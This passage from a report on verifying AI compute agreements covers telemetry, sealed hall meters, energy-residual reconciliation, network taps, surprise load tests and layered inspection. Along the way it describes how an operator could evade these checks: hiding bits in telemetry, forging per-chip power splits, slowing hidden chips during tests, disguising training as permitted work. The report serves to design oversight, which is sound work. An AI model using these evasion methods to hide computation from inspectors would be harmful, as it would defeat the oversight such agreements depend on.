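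Telemetry can also carry hidden data. If the imaginary data center sent out all 90,000 readings it takes each second and hid one bit in the last digit of each, it could leak 90,000 bits a second. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* suggests limiting how much telemetry, such as GPU temperatures, may leave the site. Analyzing telemetry on site would therefore protect the operator's secrets and close a route for smuggling data out.

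MIRI proposes adding metal enclosures to existing data centers, each surrounding a group of eight racks, with filters on the power cables. Jammers would drown out hidden signals, sensors would monitor for them, and inspectors would make unannounced searches for transmitters. The host would presumably want to test the jammers, as it would a sealed meter. MIRI estimates that the parts would cost $35,000 to $150,000 per group, or 0.1% to 0.5% of the price of the racks. Guards and the hardware destroyed in searches would cost extra. The estimate comes from a three-week literature survey, not a working prototype.

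The proposal allows leaks of a few thousand bits a second. At 5,000 bits a second, copying out a model with 70 billion 8-bit weights would take three and a half years. But a leak at that rate could carry about 100 words of text a second, so the limit is much better at preventing the theft of a model than at stopping an operator from sending out a secret model's answers.

Filters alone would not achieve even this limit. The most information a connection can carry, in bits per second, is

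C = B log₂(1 + S/N),

where B is the range of frequencies available in hertz, and S/N is the strength of the signal divided by that of the noise. Suppose a filter passes frequencies up to 10 kHz. A hidden signal as strong as the noise could then carry 10,000 bits a second on each cable, or 640,000 on the 64 cables that MIRI counts for each group of racks. If the inspectorate added noise 1,000 times stronger than the signal, the limit would fall to about 14 bits a second per cable and 900 for the group.

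Operators might welcome some of these defenses. For example, a metal enclosure that blocks hidden radio messages would also hinder an eavesdropper using Xiao and colleagues' method.

### Whether suppression would blind the inspectorate

An antenna outside a metal enclosure would pick up very little, so to check the chips' clock speed from their emissions, the inspectorate would have to put the antenna inside, where the jammers are. MIRI points out that whoever controls a jammer can pause it briefly to listen, or subtract the known noise from the recording. In one demonstration with ordinary radio equipment, subtraction left only about 1/8,000 of the noise power.

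Filters should affect power meters much less. A filter has to let mains current through, and it also passes the frequencies produced when training slowly raises and lowers that current. A hall meter should therefore work on either side of the filter, although nobody appears to have tested this.

The parties could also leave this slow variation alone without allowing a serious leak. By the formula above, a range of 2 Hz can carry only about 20 bits a second, even if the signal is 1,000 times stronger than the noise. The 20 kHz range that a fast chip probe uses could carry about 200,000 bits a second. The filter would have to block most of that range, so the probe would need to be on the chips' side of the filter and send its results out through a monitored connection.

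The tracker would detect fewer runs if other equipment removed the slow variation itself. Kimpson and colleagues simulated a power supply that weakened a narrow band of frequencies near that of the training cycle. Removing half of the signal made almost no difference, but removing 90% to 100% of it at around 1.0 to 1.2 Hz reduced detection from nearly every run to between 45% and 63% of runs. Batteries that smooth the whole load could have a greater effect, so the agreement should fix the positions of filters, batteries and meters together. After any change, the inspectorate could retest the meter with a known training run in one hall.

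## Checking telemetry against meters and choosing a combination

An inspectorate that receives the operator's telemetry and has its own sealed meters can check one against the other. If some chips report less energy than they draw, or do not report at all, the meters will record more energy than the telemetry does. The difference, called the residual, sets an upper limit on how much unreported hardware the site could be running.

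### The reconciliation procedure

For any period, the residual is

R = E(meter) − E(telemetry) − E(overhead),

where the overhead is everything the chips do not report, such as cooling, fans and network equipment. The calculation assumes that all the site's electricity passes through the meter, so the inspectorate has to complete the energy balance at the site's boundary first.

The inspectorate first aligns the clocks, because the meter has its own clock and the telemetry is timestamped by the operator's servers. One way is to have the operator briefly pause a hall at a moment the inspectorate chooses, then shift the telemetry until the drop in power appears at the same time in both records. If the records were 30 seconds apart and a hall's load rose by 2 MW over an hour, the two totals for that hour would differ by about 17 kilowatt-hours, which would look like 17 unreported accelerators.

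Next, the inspectorate adds up the telemetry. For each chip, it checks the energy counter for resets, then subtracts the value at the start of the period from the value at the end. It also compares the identifiers in the telemetry with those that inspectors recorded on their last visit. If a chip sent no readings, the inspectorate should count its reported energy as zero rather than accept an estimate from the operator. Any energy that chip used then becomes part of the residual.

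The inspectorate adds the overhead, measured with its own instruments where possible, and subtracts the total from the meter reading. If the residual is larger than the combined uncertainty, it investigates. It should repeat the calculation for each hall and for periods of an hour, a day and a month, because a cluster that runs for one night can go unnoticed in a monthly average.

A large negative residual also needs an explanation, although the alarm that Kimpson and colleagues propose triggers only when metered energy is too high. If the chips report more energy than the meter recorded, the sensors may be reading high or the chips may have a second, unmetered power supply.

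### Room for 670 accelerators

In the imaginary data center, suppose the telemetry adds up to 7 MW, the inspectorate estimates the overhead at 3 MW, and the site meter reads 10 MW. The residual is zero. But the telemetry could be wrong by 5% (350 kW), the overhead by 10% (300 kW) and the meter by 0.2% (20 kW). These uncertainties are illustrative. If all three errors hide consumption, they hide

350 + 300 + 20 = 670 kW.

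At 1 kW each, including cooling, that is enough for about 670 accelerators, which could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 17 days.

Engineers usually combine independent errors by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, which here gives about 460 kW. That method assumes the errors partly cancel. An operator that controls the fans and the telemetry can push both errors in the same direction, so the inspectorate should add them.

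The hidden load could be even larger if the residual is not zero. Errors alone could give an honest site a residual of up to 670 kW, so an inspectorate that wants no false alarms has to set its alarm at that level. But the same errors could also hide another 670 kW, so a residual just below the alarm level is consistent with up to 1,340 kW of unreported load. The inspectorate should therefore publish the upper limit, R + 670 kW, along with the residual, R.

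Separate meters for computing and cooling reduce the uncertainty. If the halls draw 8 MW and the cooling plant 2 MW, the inspectorate only has to estimate the 1 MW that servers and network equipment use inside the halls. A 10% error in that estimate would be 100 kW. An error of that size is plausible, since the unattributed load in the server that Kocher and colleagues tested varied by about 9% either side of its midpoint.

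The telemetry then becomes the largest source of error. To calibrate it, the inspectorate could put probes that measure total power on 100 randomly chosen chips. If the error varies between chips with a standard deviation of 2.9%, the average of 100 chips has a standard error of 0.29%. Allowing for twice the standard error gives about 40 kW, and a 0.5% error in the probes adds 35 kW, for a total of about 75 kW.

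| | Site meter only | Separate hall and cooling meters | Hall meters and calibrated telemetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telemetry error | 350 kW | 350 kW | 75 kW |
| Overhead error | 300 kW | 100 kW | 100 kW |
| Meter error | 20 kW | 16 kW | 16 kW |
| Total | 670 kW | 466 kW | 191 kW |
| Accelerators this could hide | 670 | About 580 | About 240 |
| Time for them to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | 17 days | 20 days | 48 days |

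The last two columns allow 800 W per accelerator, because a hall meter does not measure the cooling. Even with all these improvements, the unreported chips could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in less than two months.

Calibration also works only if the operator reports the other chips' readings as honestly as those of the sampled chips, so the operator must not know which chips have probes. The inspectorate can fit empty enclosures to other chips and require the operator to send a hash of every chip's readings before learning which enclosures contain probes.

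### What a small residual does not prove

If the telemetry and the meter agree, the reported energy total is plausible, but the operator could still have invented other readings, such as tensor activity, or labeled a training job as inference.

The operator could also forge the split among chips. Suppose a rack has 32 accelerators, of which 16 train a model at 600 W each and 16 are idle at 100 W each. The operator reports that all 32 are answering users' questions at 350 W each. Both versions total 11.2 kW, so no one can tell them apart using only the rack meter's total. Even if every power reading is true, the energy used only weakly limits how many operations the chips could have performed, as the large values of β showed.

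An inspectorate therefore needs a separate account of the work. Baker and colleagues describe one based on chip-hours, where one chip running for one hour is one chip-hour. The inspectorate counts the hours during which chips were active, then calculates how many of them the declared work explains:

chip-hours explained = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × assumed utilization).

The 10,000 accelerators provide 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. At an assumed utilization of 50%, each chip-hour yields 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations. If an honest operator achieves only 45% and declares all its work, about 2.3 × 10²⁵ operations, the formula accounts for only 90% of the chip-hours. The remaining 720,000 could supply 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations, so a small difference in efficiency looks like a serious violation.

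Assuming a lower utilization would avoid this false alarm, but an operator that secretly achieved 50% could then hide work. Baker and colleagues suggest the inspectorate could help operators reach the assumed efficiency, perhaps with compensation. They also suggest watching for changes in the chips' physical signals, since an undeclared improvement in efficiency might alter them.

### Surprise load tests and random chip checks

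A surprise change in load can show whether a gap comes from poor sensors or missing chips. Suppose the halls draw 8 MW, the telemetry reports 6.65 MW and the servers' overhead is 1 MW, which leaves 350 kW. The sensors may be reading 5% low, or 500 chips may be missing from the telemetry. The inspectorate orders the operator to halve the load on every declared chip. If the overhead stays the same, the two explanations predict different results:

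- Low sensors: the chips really draw 3.5 MW but report 3.325 MW, so the gap falls to 175 kW.
- Missing chips: the gap stays at 350 kW, unless the operator also slows the hidden chips.

An operator with enough warning would slow the hidden chips by half. The gap between the telemetry and the meter readings would then shrink, as it would if faulty sensors had caused it. Short notice makes this harder to do, and calibrating the sensors with probes would expose it.

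A smaller test can check how the operator has divided power among chips. The inspectorate chooses a rack at random and runs a known program on half its chips. The rack meter and the telemetry for those 16 chips should both rise by the expected amount, while the other chips' readings stay the same. If the telemetry for different chips rises, the operator's list is wrong or someone has relabeled the readings. A five-minute test uses little more than one chip-hour, so 100 tests a month would take up a tiny share of the site's capacity.

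If a test is visible, the operator's software could report truthfully only until it ends, so tests should resemble ordinary jobs as far as possible. The load test checks the readings and the wiring. The same visit could also check the detector with Kimpson's positive control, a known training run that a working detector should flag.

Inspectors should also examine randomly chosen chips. For each chip, they would read the permanent identifier, confirm the location and connections, and compare a probe or rack meter with the telemetry for the preceding hours. If the operator had falsified the records of 100 of the 10,000 chips, checking 300 chips would find at least one of them about 95% of the time. If it had falsified only 16, the chance would be about 39% on one visit and over 99% after 12 visits with new random samples. These figures assume that checking a falsified chip always reveals the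 falsification and that the falsification continues between visits.

Random checks work best against an operator that wants to remain in the agreement. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* calls such an operator a covert adversary. It has to avoid detection every time, because the inspectorate needs to catch it only once. This advantage is much smaller if the operator can dismiss each discovery as a malfunction.

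### Four positions on where to start

Researchers and advocates disagree about which instrument an agreement should mainly rely on.

The least demanding option is to start with telemetry that operators publish voluntarily. The counters already exist, and labeled recordings from publicly funded computing centers would let researchers develop common standards before there is any treaty. The obvious objection is that the operators most likely to cheat would not volunteer. A company might also use its participation to resist stricter inspections.

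Others would put the effort into secure telemetry on the chip. Baker and colleagues say that on-chip methods could eventually leave the smallest margin of error because they can record the code and data directly, whereas verifiers using outside instruments have to infer what a chip did. But the chip must then be both fast and secure. The hardware security experts they interviewed said that manufacturers are reluctant to give up performance for security and rarely ask leading outside laboratories to test their products. A rival state would also have to trust the chipmaker.

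These problems are a reason to use external sensors. The inspectorate can buy them from suppliers it trusts, design them mainly for security and add them to existing data centers. However, their precision is limited. Baker and colleagues think they suit agreements in which a small share of undeclared computation does not matter, probably in the early years. Later, more efficient programs and a larger supply of chips would make the same share more dangerous. Keeping the margin of error small could require a sensor on every chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them.

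The fourth position makes network taps the main evidence. A tap copies the data passing through a cable. In *A system overview*, the inspectorate receives only hashes of the traffic, and the operator must later supply randomly chosen parts of the original data to a sealed facility. At least three computers there repeat the computation, including one trusted by the operator, one by the inspectorate and one by a third party. Their outputs must match before any result leaves the facility.

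The paper argues that totals such as training FLOP, or the share of computing used for training, reveal too little to check compliance with many rules that governments might want. An approved model gives similar power readings whether someone uses it to help a student or commit fraud, but its prompts and answers would distinguish the two. The paper's optional second source of evidence is memory challenges rather than power readings. These challenges are similar to the test that fills a GPU with random data. The paper's analog sensors monitor for radio and sound that could carry data past the taps.

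### What network taps can miss

Taps are cheapest on the cables between the data center and the outside world, where the traffic is mostly text. Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that 256 GPUs answering users' questions at full capacity send out less than one gigabit a second. Even if traffic were 100 times that estimate, the parts for a data center with 200,000 GPUs would cost about $885,000, or about 0.01% of the cost of a comparable data center. Stock exchanges already use similar equipment to keep precise records of trades.

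But a tap at the boundary does not directly detect hidden work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* describes the tap's purpose as preventing an operator from secretly sending out the results of that work. An operator could still train a prohibited model and leave it on the site until the agreement ended. Inspectors must also guard the building, or someone could carry the model out on a disk.

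Taps inside the data center can record the chips' exchanges during training, but the traffic is so heavy that Cankaya expects the inspectorate to record only random samples. Optical cables are relatively easy to tap with passive splitters, but many newer systems connect the chips within a rack by copper, and tapping copper needs active equipment and probably the manufacturer's help. Some groups of Google's AI chips contain more than 9,000 accelerators, and Cankaya points out that taps placed between groups would miss an entire frontier training run if one group completed it alone. Encrypted traffic is also a problem if the operator cannot or will not supply the keys.

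A sealed hall meter fills part of this gap because training that never crosses a tap still uses electricity, so the meter could record a load that the declared traffic does not explain. The meter cannot identify the model, and the tap may do so only if the data passes through it. Neither instrument needs new AI chips. For verifying a training limit agreed between rival states, combining a meter with a tap seems more promising than relying on telemetry alone, although nobody has tested the two together in a working data center.

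### When two layers are independent

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification:

- security features on the chips
- network taps
- analog sensors
- whistleblower programs
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

Each full layer is meant to be able to verify compliance by itself. It would have to confirm that the work is declared accurately and follows the rules, that declared chips do nothing else, and that no large clusters are hidden.

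A power meter is only part of the sensor layer. It helps detect undeclared work on known chips, but the layer also needs re-execution to confirm the declared work and chip tracking to find other sites. Baker and colleagues call their layers "largely independent", and expect that people will still be able to circumvent the technical ones until researchers make substantial progress.

Two layers are independent if defeating one does not make the other easier to defeat. Suppose each misses 20% of violations. If the misses are independent, both layers miss a violation

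0.20 × 0.20 = 4%

of the time. Now suppose one trick defeats both layers in 10% of cases, and the rest of their misses are independent. Each layer still misses 20%, but together they miss about 11%. An inspectorate that multiplied the separate rates would expect to miss only about a third as many violations as it really does.

Some shared failures are easy to overlook. A GPU counter and a metered power strip measure power in different places, but if both report through the operator's network, one program could falsify both. Sealed meters and taps may depend on the same guards and cameras. If both off-chip layers use the same computers for re-execution, a hidden flaw in those computers could corrupt both results. Instruments installed only at declared sites will all miss an undeclared site.

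The same disguise can also work against different instruments if they rely on similar patterns. Diluted LoRA, for example, was the hardest disguise to detect for both Rahman and Tajdari's telemetry classifier and Gargiulo and Kulp's current probe. Adding a current probe to telemetry protects against invented readings, but may add much less protection against work disguised to look normal.

Staff can provide evidence that shares few of these weaknesses. The developers' papers list 287 contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. Someone who helped with a hidden run, or falsified readings to conceal it, could report it. Baker and colleagues propose that employees regularly visit an office controlled by the inspectorate, so that a whistleblower's visit would not stand out. A state could still restrict a secret project to a few loyal people, and automating AI research could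 reduce the number of people needed.

### Matching instruments to the agreement

The choice of instruments depends on the rule being enforced as much as on the adversary. To enforce a cap on the number of chips a country owns, inspectors do not need to know what the chips compute. To check that a company runs the model it advertises, they need to verify the declared work, and a power meter adds little to that check. The table gives a reasonable starting combination for each case.

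| Agreement | Adversary | Recommended instruments | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary reporting | Operator with little reason to cheat | Open telemetry and occasional calibration | Cheaters need not join |
| Reports of large training runs | Cloud customer | The cloud provider's telemetry | Runs split among several providers |
| Reports of large training runs | Company that controls its software | Telemetry, sealed hall meters, surprise tests and a whistleblower program | Training disguised as permitted work |
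| Cap on the number of chips | State | Chip tracking and physical counts, with meters to detect extra racks | Hidden sites |
| Shutdown of declared chips | State | Sealed hall meters and searches for other power feeds | Chips moved elsewhere |
| Limit on training, with inference allowed | Rival state | Sealed meters near the chips, network taps, re-execution and slow links between groups of chips | Small or highly efficient hidden runs |
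| Only approved models or uses | Rival state | Network taps and re-execution, with meters to detect unreported machines | Results kept on site, and disputes about what an answer was for |

Scher and Thiergart propose the slow links. They suggest dividing chips into groups of, for example, 128. Chips within a group could exchange data quickly, but the connection out of it would be fast enough only for text. Users could still receive answers, but the groups could not efficiently combine their results to train a large model. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing the operator's code. The limit would be less effective against training methods that exchange data rarely, and it would not stop an operator from training a small model inside one group.

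### Cost, readiness and retrofit

*A system overview* recommends keeping verification below 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally below 1%. For the imaginary data center's $300 million of chips, 1% is $3 million. If Cankaya's estimate scales with the number of GPUs, parts for boundary taps would cost about $44,000. Internal taps would cost 0.2–1.5% of the cost of the whole data center, or at least $600,000 to $4.5 million here. Guards, inspections and a sealed facility for re-execution would cost extra.

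| Instrument | Readiness | Adding it to an existing site |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary telemetry | Available now | Needs software and storage |
| Signed telemetry | Needs further development by chipmakers | Firmware on some chips, replacement of others |
| Sealed hall meters | Ordinary meters exist; nobody has shown a complete sealed system for AI | Practical, with some electrical work |
| Probes on every chip | Laboratory tests | Difficult, especially on shared boards |
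| Boundary taps | Parts exist; the secure design needs a prototype | Practical at a small number of cables |
| Internal taps | Uncertain on fast optical links and harder on copper | Depends on the network |

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* estimates that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version of its boundary device in a few months. That estimate does not cover testing the device against a state adversary or installing it in many countries. Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that most verification methods needed years of research, but noted that greater access can often replace missing technology. Inspectors can count chips and install cameras immediately if governments let them in. Access may therefore matter more than sensor quality at the start of an agreement.

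### From an alarm to a finding

When a residual exceeds its limit, the inspectorate should first examine its own instruments. It can compare the meter's two sensors, check the clocks and seals, and recalculate the residual from the original readings. It should ask the operator for maintenance logs and an explanation only after these checks. Baker and colleagues recommend a permanent commission of experts from both sides for such questions, as in earlier arms control agreements.

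If the explanation is inadequate, inspectors can narrow the search by calculating a residual for each hall, moving portable meters to the suspect racks and counting the chips again. The IAEA similarly responds to some ambiguous findings by taking a new inventory of a plant's nuclear material. Inspectors could then run a surprise load test and re-execute the work declared for the hours in question.

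More intrusive steps would need the operator's cooperation. The parties could open encrypted recordings, let the analysis software release more than a yes or no, or let selected people examine the code. Baker and colleagues would start with the operator's own employees, who may already have access to the code, before letting the inspectorate read it. In an extreme case, the inspectorate could demand that the operator pause the suspect cluster, which would do serious harm to an innocent operator.

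The agreement should set deadlines based on the size of the unexplained load. One megawatt could power about 1,000 accelerators, which would need about 12 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so a two-week deadline for answering a letter would be too long. If the evidence suggested that the whole site was training, the inspectorate would have only 28 hours.

Investigators also have to decide who is responsible. A cloud customer may have deceived the operator, or the operator may have deceived its government. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring each party to report violations it could reasonably detect, so that a failure to report becomes evidence of involvement. The final finding should distinguish a proven violation from a technical fault, a refusal to cooperate and an unresolved case. To deter operators from accumulating many small, ambiguous violations, Baker and colleagues would allow partial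 penalties even when no single case is conclusive.
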